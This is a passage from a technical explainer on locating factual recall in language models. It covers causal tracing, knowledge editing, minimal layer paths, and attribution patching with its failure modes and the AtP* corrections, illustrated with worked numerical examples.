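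The result refutes the idea that a fact's trace shows which layer to edit. It does not refute the traces as measurements of activations, and Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the last subject token. The result also does not show that the original fact was stored somewhere else. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

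They find this idea surprising because, they say, transformer layers are not interchangeable. They cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Meng and colleagues cited for the opposite conclusion. Neither group directly tested whether layers are interchangeable in GPT models.

A single fact's trace may also be too unstable to predict much. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the peak for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when the prompt changed from "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only two facts, but if such shifts are common, they would weaken the correlation with edit success even if each fact had a fixed location.

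### Recall in three stages

The mismatch between tracing and editing led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They propose three stages, which they illustrate with "Beats Music is owned by" and the answer "Apple":

1. Early MLP layers enrich the state at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
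2. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token use this information to extract the right attribute from the subject's state.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests when information reaches the last token by blocking that token's attention to chosen earlier tokens. The block covers every head in a window of adjacent layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and was tested on about 1,200 facts per model. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does. Causal tracing could not have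 shown this order, because it corrupts only the subject. Information can still reach the last token through layers outside the window, so the drops may understate how much the model depends on each route.

Geva and colleagues examined the first stage by converting the state at the last subject token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the higher layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens came from a list of words in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. This supports the claim that MLP layers add most of the information about the subject. But the measure counts related words rather than correct answers, and zeroing outputs may put the model into unusual states.

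For the third stage, they converted each attention layer's output at the last token in the same way. For 68.2% of facts, the top token from at least one layer matched the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the share for attention layers to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the attention heads did more than copy a top-ranked answer from it.

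Some factual knowledge may be stored in the attention heads. When an attention layer extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map part of the subject's name to that answer in about 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. They computed these mappings from single-token embeddings, which only approximate the states a head receives. Still, the result conflicts with the hypothesis that only the middle MLP layers hold facts. For these facts, the subject's state might only need to identify the subject clearly enough for a later head to supply the answer.

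### Minimal paths through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines the enrichment stage more closely, looking at which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. Hochman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

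A "lock" patch copies the states at the subject's tokens from one layer into all higher layers, so the subject gets no further processing. All other tokens continue as usual and can still attend to the locked states. The earliest layer at which the subject could be locked with the model still giving the right answer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The subject's own processing can therefore stop early, but "German" may not yet be written out in the locked state. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that a later attention head may supply it.

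An "isolate" patch tests whether the model can also skip layers before that point. It uses a second prompt with a different subject and answer, here Bill Gates and "English". Only a chosen set of layers processes Merkel's name. The first receives the name's embeddings, and each of the others receives the output of the previous chosen layer. In the skipped layers, the subject's tokens carry the states from the Gates prompt, so later tokens that attend to them there get information about Gates instead of Merkel. If the model still answers "German", it does not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

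Hochman and colleagues search for a minimal set as follows:

1. Use the lock patch to find the layer where processing can stop. For Merkel, this is layer 9.
2. From the embeddings, jump to the highest layer that still leads to "German". Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works.
3. From the output of that layer, look for the next highest jump that works. This leads to layer 8.
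4. Stop when locking the latest output is enough for the right answer.

The resulting layers, 4 and 8, form a minimal path for this fact. To find alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the limit from the first step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average length, including the embeddings | 5.91 | 7.97 |
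| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average skip in alternative paths | 6.46 | 10.4 |
| Average last layer of alternative paths | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts needed several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one layer retrieves the whole fact. The alternative paths suggest that the enrichment stage also has redundancy, like that provided by backup heads in the last token's processing. In about a third of the prompts, combining the start of a primary path with the end of an alternative one also worked. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths used every layer up to the path's end.

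The information at the end of a primary path is necessary for recall but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's states above the end of the path with those from the other prompt, the model failed in more than 99% of cases. When they supplied only the final state and put the other subject's states in all lower layers, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Later tokens must often read from earlier steps of the path as well, so no single layer marks the point where recall is complete.

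The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the procedure. When the skipped layers carried the latest Merkel state instead of states from the Gates prompt, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, though their length hardly changed. The search also takes the largest jump at every step, so it may miss other paths. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a path that works under intervention may play no part in a normal run.

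They use their results to explain why tracing and editing can point to different layers. They argue that recall requires several transformations of the subject's state, and that an edit can succeed at any of these transformations, whether or not the fact is stored there. This explanation is plausible for edits in early layers, but they did not edit any weights to test it. It also doesn't easily explain why ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, well past the depth where the primary paths end in Llama and Qwen. Hase and colleagues' override hypothesis fits that result better, since a late layer can write a new answer into the subject's state as long as some later head still reads it.

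### Other architectures and facts that change over time

Most of the early evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) finds a smaller difference. In its traces of Qwen2.5-7B, early attention layers contribute visibly, but MLP layers at the last subject token are still the main early site.

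Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so the subject's last token is no better placed than the others to combine the parts of the name. Even so, Park and Jo traced facts to the same early-to-middle MLP site at that token in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, though the peaks were weaker and more diffuse than in comparable left-to-right models. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with this site, so they chose the layers by testing them. With MEMIT, 82–86% of the edits in LLaDA and 93–95% of those in Dream produced the new answer, depending on the generation settings. Most of these edits used single-token answers, and longer answers were much harder to edit.

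In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Patching the whole layer cannot show which expert matters. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) therefore patched single experts at the last token of the prompt. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B, one of 128 experts accounted for 51.4% of the average logit difference recovered by restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts per token, the expert they selected had no special effect, but patching the pair chosen by the router worked better than patching other pairs. Lu and colleagues state that these effects do not identify where knowledge is stored. Their patches are also at the last token, so they concern how the model turns recalled information into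 an answer, not the early site.

Some facts change over time, so a prompt like "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct answers, and a year picks one of them. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) put the year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", so that the subject's tokens could attend to it. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found two ways the year influences the answer. In one, the subject's tokens attend to the year, and their state comes to favour the right club. In the other, the last token attends to the year directly, and upper MLP layers turn that information into a preference for one answer.

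Niwa and colleagues opened one route at a time while blocking attention to the year from everywhere else. In 73–82% of the cases where at least one route helped, both did. The subject's state contributed more for political offices, while the direct route usually contributed more for sports teams. A strong trace at "Ronaldo" would therefore show only part of how the model chooses the club. The upper MLP layers involved in the choice are also far from the site that Meng and colleagues identified.

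### Information flow, computation, storage and editing

Statements about where a fact "is" in a model can mean four things, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

**Information flow** concerns which positions carry information about the subject, and at what depth. Restoring states and blocking attention both test this directly, and both indicate that the information gathers at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers and later moves to the end of the prompt. This is the best-supported of the four claims, although the peak at the last subject token is weaker when researchers replace the subject with another instead of adding noise.

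Computation here means turning the subject's name into information the model can use to answer. Experiments that sever or zero MLP layers, along with isolate patches, support a role for several early-to-middle MLP layers working together, with attention playing a larger part in some models. They do not support assigning a fact to one layer, and an isolate patch can show only that the model *can* work without a layer.

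A model stores facts in its weights, so patching activations cannot settle where a fact is stored. Geva and colleagues analyze the weights of attention heads directly, but their analysis relies on an approximation. ROME changes weights, but the change may override a fact stored elsewhere. Similarly, if editing one layer erased a fact, the edited layer might only be suppressing an answer that other layers supply. Where a model stores a given fact therefore remains an open question.

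Researchers can find the best layer to edit by making the edits and measuring the results. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) did this in three models and found that editing one well-chosen layer per model usually works almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. With a revised version of ROME in GPT-2 XL, editing a single layer gave 98.7% accuracy on the edited CounterFact prompts, compared with 100% when every fact had its own best layer. Tracing was better than random choice at finding such a layer. But on the WikiBio dataset, the layer chosen by tracing gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the best single layer. A method that compares each layer's gradients for the old and new answers reached 74.8% and needed far less computation.

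In some models, tracing may be a better guide to where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. That comparison uses effects averaged over many facts, as Meng and colleagues' did, so it is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that the trace of an individual fact gives little information about where to edit it.

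## Attribution patching: estimating every effect from one backward pass

Exact patching takes one model run for each activation tested. The Space Needle trace in GPT-2 XL takes only 336 runs because it tests whole residual-stream states on a seven-token prompt. Testing every neuron at the same seven positions would take more than two million runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the model's gradients. Nanda developed the method in early 2022 while working with Anthropic's interpretability team. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that researchers had already used similar formulas for pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least.

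### The first-order estimate

Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its activation in the other run. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of this one activation. The exact effect of the patch is

exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion expresses the value of a smooth function at one point through its value, slope and curvature at another:

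M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + higher-order terms

The gradient ∇M(a) contains one slope for each coordinate of a, and the matrix H describes how these slopes change as a moves. Attribution patching keeps only the slope term:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Suppose a is (1, 0, 2), a′ is (2, −1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 3). The activations differ by (1, −1, 0), so the products are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the estimate is 0.7. The third coordinate has the largest gradient but contributes nothing, because it is the same in both runs. A component gets a high score only if its activation differs between the prompts and influences the output.

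The gradient covers every route from the component to the output, including routes through later heads and MLP layers. The estimate therefore approximates the same indirect effect that an exact patch measures, not just the component's direct contribution to the logits. The error consists of the terms that the estimate leaves out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how to calculate the largest of them, the curvature term, using extra compute.

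### Why one backward pass is enough

The gradients come from backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the computation with the chain rule. A small example shows why it yields every slope at once. Let a = 2, b = 3a = 6 and c = a² = 4, and let the output be M = b × c = 24. Going backward:

1. The slope of M with respect to b is c, or 4.
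2. The slope of M with respect to c is b, or 6.
3. A change in a reaches M through both b and c. Its slope is 4 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 36, where 3 and 4 are the slopes of b and c with respect to a.

The third step reuses the results of the first two. The backward pass through a transformer likewise uses the gradients for later activations to compute those for earlier ones, so a single pass produces the gradient for every residual-stream state, head output and neuron. Training uses these gradients only to work out how to change the weights, whereas attribution patching stores them and uses them directly.

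One backward pass is enough because the output measure is a single number. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) contrasts the backward method with a forward one, which would need a separate pass for each input variable.

According to *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a backward pass takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function itself, however many variables there are. The drawback is memory use, since the program has to store the intermediate values of the forward pass or compute them again. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* explains that, in the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

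### The algorithm in both directions

Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass through the run that would receive the patch:

```
clean   = activations of all components on the clean prompt
corrupt = activations of all components on the corrupted prompt

Denoising (clean activations into the corrupted run)
    grad = gradient of M for all components, in the corrupted run
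    for each component c:
        score[c] = sum((clean[c] - corrupt[c]) * grad[c])

Noising (corrupted activations into the clean run)
    grad = gradient of M for all components, in the clean run
    for each component c:
        score[c] = sum((corrupt[c] - clean[c]) * grad[c])
```

If M is the logit difference, a component that supports the right answer gets a positive score in denoising and a negative one in noising. Nanda's examples use denoising, while Kramár and colleagues mainly use noising. Computing scores for both directions requires only one more backward pass than computing them for one.

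When averaging scores over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues first take their absolute values, because a component that helps on some prompts and harms on others could otherwise average out to nearly zero. However, the resulting average no longer distinguishes helpful components from harmful ones.

An exact patch has the same effect whether a neuron is recorded before or after its nonlinear function, but the choice can affect the estimate. Kramár and colleagues record the value after the function, so the difference between the runs already includes the function's exact response and the gradient has one fewer nonlinearity to approximate.

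The output measure must also have a useful slope. Accuracy doesn't, because it stays constant until the answer flips. Logit difference is a linear function of the final logits, so it may suit the method especially well. Kramár and colleagues instead used the negative log-probability of the right answer, and in a small comparison of three measures, the choice seemed to make little difference.

Attribution patching can also work without a second prompt. For zero ablation, a′ is zero and the estimate becomes −a · ∇M(a). Nanda applies this to attention weights with the sign reversed, multiplying each weight by its gradient. For GPT-2 small on the 14-token prompt about John and Mary, this gives 15,120 scores, one for each head and each pair of positions it can connect. The scores filter out heads that attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer. But without a corrupted prompt to control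 for what the task shares with other text, they also highlight connections that only help the model recognise that a name should come next.

### What the calculation saves

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes per prompt pair. The table compares this with one exact run per patch.

| Patches | Exact runs | Cost relative to attribution patching |
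|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, every head, all positions together | 1,200 | 300 times |
| GPT-2 XL, every head at each of 100 positions | 120,000 | 30,000 times |
| GPT-2 XL, every neuron at each of 100 positions | 30.7 million | 7.7 million times |
| Chinchilla 70B, every neuron at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 675 million times |

Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. At ten forward passes per second, patching all its neurons on one prompt pair would take more than eight years, and averaging over 100 pairs would take 100 times as long.

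Nanda concedes that the 30,000-fold figure is somewhat unfair to exact patching, because a sensible experimenter would not test every head at every position. One could first patch each head at all positions together, then split only the most important heads by position. With 20 such heads, this takes 1,200 + 20 × 100 = 3,200 runs, which is 800 times the compute of attribution patching but manageable for a model the size of GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching has the greatest advantage for neurons and other small components, where even the coarse first stage would need hundreds of thousands of runs.

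### When the slope misleads

Suppose the output is 10 × sigmoid(a), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The output curve is steep around a = 0 and almost flat when a is far from zero. Its slope is 2.5 at a = 0 and 0.18 at a = 4.

| Patch | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| From 0 to 4 | 10.0 | 4.82 |
| From 4 to 0 | −0.71 | −4.82 |

For the small patch, the estimate is almost perfect. For the patch from 0 to 4, it is about twice the exact effect, because it extends the steep initial slope past the point where the curve levels off. An effect that large is impossible, since the output starts at 5 and can't exceed 10. For the reverse patch, the estimate uses the slope on the flat part of the curve and is only about 15% of the exact effect.

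The same nonlinearity can therefore cause an overestimate in one direction and an underestimate in the other. If the component's activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, the denoising estimate is too large and the noising estimate is close to zero. Swapping the two values swaps the errors. A large gap between the two estimates can be a sign of these errors, although the exact effects can also differ between directions when components interact.

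A sigmoid converts a logit difference into a probability, which is another reason not to use probability as the output measure. An attention weight is also a sigmoid of its own score when the other scores stay fixed, so its slope is almost zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues fix the attention case by recalculating the attention weights exactly.

Neither noising nor denoising is always safer. On the indirect-object task, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

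### Which scores add up

Each score is a sum of products, so experimenters can split it into parts or combine it with other scores. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Experimenters can therefore calculate the scores once, start with the layers, and then examine the parts of any layer without running the model again. A layer's total can still hide important parts, because scores of 2 and −2 from two heads add up to zero.

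Scores from different layers do not add up in this way. Suppose head A in layer 7 outputs 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Head B in layer 8 outputs twice A's output, and the output measure is A + B. Changing from the corrupted prompt to the clean one raises the measure from 0 to 3. Head A scores 3, because its gradient includes the route through B, and head B scores 2. The scores sum to 5 because both include the contribution of 2 that passes from A through B. For the same reason, one cannot add the scores of a layer's heads and neurons in GPT-2, where the heads' output is part of the input to the same layer's MLP.

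Even within a layer, the exact effects of separate parts may not add up to the effect of patching them together, although the estimates always do. Let the output be 10 × sigmoid(a + b), where a and b are two neurons that both go from 0 to 2. The estimates are 5 for each neuron and 10 for the pair. The exact effects are 3.8 for each neuron but 4.8 for the pair, because either neuron alone brings the sigmoid close to its maximum. Checking the estimates with one exact patch of the whole layer takes little compute. If the patch's effect is far from the sum of the estimates, the slopes give poor estimates for at least some of the layer's parts or for their combination.

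We can divide a residual-stream state's score in the same way among the earlier components that wrote to it. Scores for individual connections are based on this division.

### Small and large activations

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The estimates agreed well with the patches for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and they recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. They also agreed for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. They were poor for whole residual-stream states, though they still roughly showed where the information went.

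Nanda's main explanation is the size of the patch. A linear approximation works best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the residual stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas patching a residual-stream state replaces all of it at that position. Patching the first MLP layer's output is also a large change, because the stream contains little else at that point. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There may be no meaningful path between the embeddings of two different words, so the gradient at one may be little use for estimating the effect of switching to the other.

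Layer normalisation makes the effects of large patches harder to estimate. This rescaling step, which contributes to self-repair just before the logits, also comes before every attention and MLP layer. Because it brings every state to a standard length, the gradient-based estimate leaves out any part of a patch that points along the current state.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the state is (1, 0), normalisation scales it to length 1, and the output measure is the first coordinate minus the second. A patch that replaces the state with (0, 1) moves the measure from 1 to −1, so the exact effect is −2. The estimate is only −1, because it includes the new content in the second coordinate but not the loss of the old content in the first, which lies along the current state. For a small patch to (1, 0.1), the estimate of −0.100 is close to the exact effect of −0.104. Nanda had expected estimates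 for residual-stream states near the last layer to be almost perfect, since little remains after them except the conversion to logits, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate.

A possible remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this gives the correct −2. But if the patch doubles the state to (2, 0), the exact effect is zero, and the constant factor wrongly gives 1. Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry of this case and found that a constant factor improves the estimate when the two states have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It often makes the estimate worse when the states are close together, as they are when patching heads and neurons. They did not test the remedy on a language model.

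Attribution patching can also miss an effect when a large activation carries both inputs of an AND gate. Suppose the output is p × q, and both signals are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Restoring p alone has no effect, and the estimate is correctly zero because the slope with respect to p equals q, which is 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring a residual-stream state that carries both signals raises the output to 1, but the estimate is still zero because both slopes are zero.

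Like the exact patch, the estimate misses a component that carries only p. Nanda defends the method largely on the grounds that it tends to fail where patching one activation at a time would also fail. An experimenter who already knows about q can restore it first and then recompute the gradients, which gives p its full score of 1. Each such change to the run requires a new backward pass.

### Results in other models

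*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.006. The paper's method, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from a modified backward pass, reached 0.956. Across the models, its advantage was greatest for residual-stream states and MLP outputs and smaller for attention outputs. The modified pass holds normalisation factors constant, which fits Nanda's diagnosis. But it also holds attention weights and parts of the MLP nonlinearity constant, so the improvement does not show which of these caused the errors.

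The correlation can be near zero even when many estimates are good, because it is sensitive to extreme values and one badly misjudged layer can overwhelm the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components account for 80% of the total error.

How closely the estimates match the exact effects can also vary between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946. In π0.5, changing a direction in the instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of any change tested, but its exact effect was negative. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly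 too small in later ones.

### Estimates as a source of hypotheses

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find hypotheses, not to confirm them. The experimenter estimates the effect of every component, picks those with the largest estimates, and runs exact patching on them. Inflated estimates do little harm, because one exact run per component is enough to catch them. A false negative, a component with a large exact effect but a small estimate, is more serious because it may never be picked for exact patching.

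Some errors even help with this kind of search. When a name mover fails, a backup head's response can be strongly nonlinear as the patch is applied, yet leave little net effect once the patch is complete. An exact patch then gives the head a score near zero, but attribution patching may give it a large one because it uses the local slope. That score misstates the size of the effect, and possibly its sign, but it helps researchers find a head worth studying.

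Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest exact effects in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Checking components in order of their estimated effects took fewer passes than any alternative they tried, such as patching components in random order or in groups. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts, so its success does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found nearly all of the ten largest neuron effects by measuring the exact effects of the neurons with the largest estimates.

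*Weight Patching* (2026) takes the same approach but replaces a model's weights instead of its activations. It screens neurons with a first-order score and uses exact replacement only for attention heads and the top candidates.

Nanda also guesses that the estimates should be most reliable for heads that move information between positions, for moderate changes such as an attention weight rising from 0.3 to 0.7, and for components close to the output measure. They should be less reliable for token embeddings, for circuits that rely on a few MLP layers, and for early components whose signals pass through many nonlinear steps. Distance to the measure matters more than distance to the end of the network, so an experimenter can bring the measure closer to early components by using an internal quantity, such as the activation of a later neuron.

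The number of candidates to check depends on how serious it would be to miss a large effect. Patching the top 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 120,000 combinations of head and position takes 1,000 runs, less than 1% of the full sweep. For the other 119,000, the estimate is the only evidence that the effect is small.

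## Missed components: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attribution patching can give a small estimate to a component with a large exact effect, and most components never get an exact patch that would reveal the error. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes. Attention weights near 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes, so the estimates can miss queries and keys that redirect a head's attention. A component's effects along different routes can also nearly cancel, and then a small error in estimating one of them can bring the total estimate close to zero. Their method, AtP\*, combines a fix for each problem.

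### Attention weights near 0 or 1

A head scores each position by comparing its query with that position's key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Let a(j) be the score for position j, s(j) its weight, and g(j) the slope of the output measure M with respect to that weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope with respect to the score:

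∂M/∂a(j) = s(j) × Σ s(k) [g(j) − g(k)], summed over all other positions k

If s(j) is close to 0, the factor in front makes the slope tiny. If s(j) is close to 1, every other weight is close to 0, so each term in the sum is tiny. In both cases the attention is saturated, and the gradient is tiny even when a patch would move the head's attention elsewhere.

Suppose a name mover head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the attention score for "Mary" is 6 higher. The attention weights are then 0.9975 and 0.0025. Suppose also that the slope of the logit difference is 2 with respect to Mary's weight and −1 with respect to John's. Its slope with respect to Mary's score is then 0.9975 × 0.0025 × 3, or about 0.0074. A patch to Mary's key lowers her score by 12, which swaps the two weights. If everything after the weights is linear, the exact effect is −2.99. Attribution patching estimates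 the effect as −12 × 0.0074 = −0.089, only 3% of the exact value.

### Recomputing the attention step

Kramár and colleagues' repair calculates the change in attention exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. For queries under noising, it works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to get the gradient for each weight.
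3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights w′ that the head would have if only that query changed.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by that weight's gradient and add up the products.

The repaired estimate for a query is

estimate = Σ [w′(k) − w(k)] × ∂M/∂w(k), summed over all positions k

where w(k) is the clean weight. The same formula applied to the key patch in the example gives −0.995 × 2 + 0.995 × (−1) = −2.99, which matches the exact effect.

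Keys generally take more work because every query from a key's position onward uses that key. The repaired estimate therefore sums the formula's result over all these queries. Recomputing the full softmax for every key-query pair would take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt length.

A shortcut makes the compute for correcting the keys grow with only the square of the sequence length. Changing one key changes only one score per query, so the other attention weights stay in the same proportion to each other. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch lowers the first to 0.2, the other two still have a ratio of 3 to 1, so they become 0.6 and 0.2. The new first weight can be calculated with a sigmoid, without recomputing the softmax. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

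The gradient still approximates everything after the attention weights. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises further downstream, so they consider such repairs incomplete.

The slope formula can also miss a component when two positions share the attention and contribute equally to the output, because g(j) − g(k) is then zero for that pair. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. They call this attention self-repair, and it acts like the OR gates described earlier.

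Recomputing the attention weights doesn't help, because the exact effect of a single patch is also close to zero. Edin and colleagues instead flatten the attention weights during the backward pass to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together. They combine this with two other changes to the gradient in a method called GIM. GIM's scores aren't meant to estimate the effect of a single patch, which may be why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than ordinary attribution patching at predicting single-patch effects in 12 of 13 comparisons.

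### Opposed effects

A component can push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. For example, a later MLP layer may partly offset a head's contribution to the leading answer.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, so its exact total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% too small. If both effects had the same sign, the same error would change the total from 1.90 to 1.99, an increase of less than 5%.

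An error in the other direction would give 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, nearly twice the exact effect. This estimate is also poor, but it moves the component up the ranking, where an exact patch can correct it.

### Dropping one layer at a time

The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the routes through the layer no longer count. If the layer carried one side of a cancellation, the other side becomes visible. For a model with L layers, the score for one prompt pair is

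score = [1/(L−1)] × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|, summed over all L layers

The absolute values keep the separate estimates from cancelling again, but they discard the sign. Dividing by L−1 instead of L accounts for the layer that contains the component, because dropping that layer cuts off the component completely and always gives zero.

Suppose the component with effects of +1.00 and −0.90 is in layer 2 of a six-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 5.

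| Layer dropped | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2, which contains the component | 0 |
| 5, which carries the indirect effect | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 4 or 6 | 0.01 each |

The score is (1.00 + 4 × 0.01)/5 = 0.21, compared with 0.01 before the repair and an exact effect of 0.10. In a deeper model, the one informative pass has less weight in the average. With 36 layers, the depth of Pythia-12B, the same component would score (1.00 + 34 × 0.01)/35, or about 0.04. This is still about four times the original estimate and might be high enough for the experimenter to check the component.

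GradDrop should rarely make a good estimate much worse. Most components' effects do not depend on most layers, so most of the L estimates equal the ordinary one, and their average cannot be much smaller. The average can be much larger only if there was a lot of cancellation. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a plausibility argument and rely on their experiments to confirm it.

Dropping each of the L layers in turn takes L additional backward passes. Each is identical to the ordinary backward pass until it reaches the dropped layer, so reusing the shared part reduces the total to the equivalent of (L+1)/2 passes. For 36 layers, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes.

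Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explained the misses by dividing the direct effect by the total effect. In the example above, this ratio is 10. For the three most serious neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the opposing effects must both have passed through later layers.

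### Tests on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models, studying neurons and attention separately. For attention, they treated each head's query, key, value and output as distinct components. They also counted each token position as a separate component.

They used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets:

- In the city pair, the clean prompt gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country. The corrupted prompt gives Beijing.
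- In the indirect-object pair, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives someone a drink. The corrupted prompt has Ashley give the drink.
- The random pair consists of two unrelated pieces of text.
- A set of 120 indirect-object pairs uses six names in all possible arrangements.
- A set of 100 pairs tests the choice between "a" and "an", with ten objects for each article.

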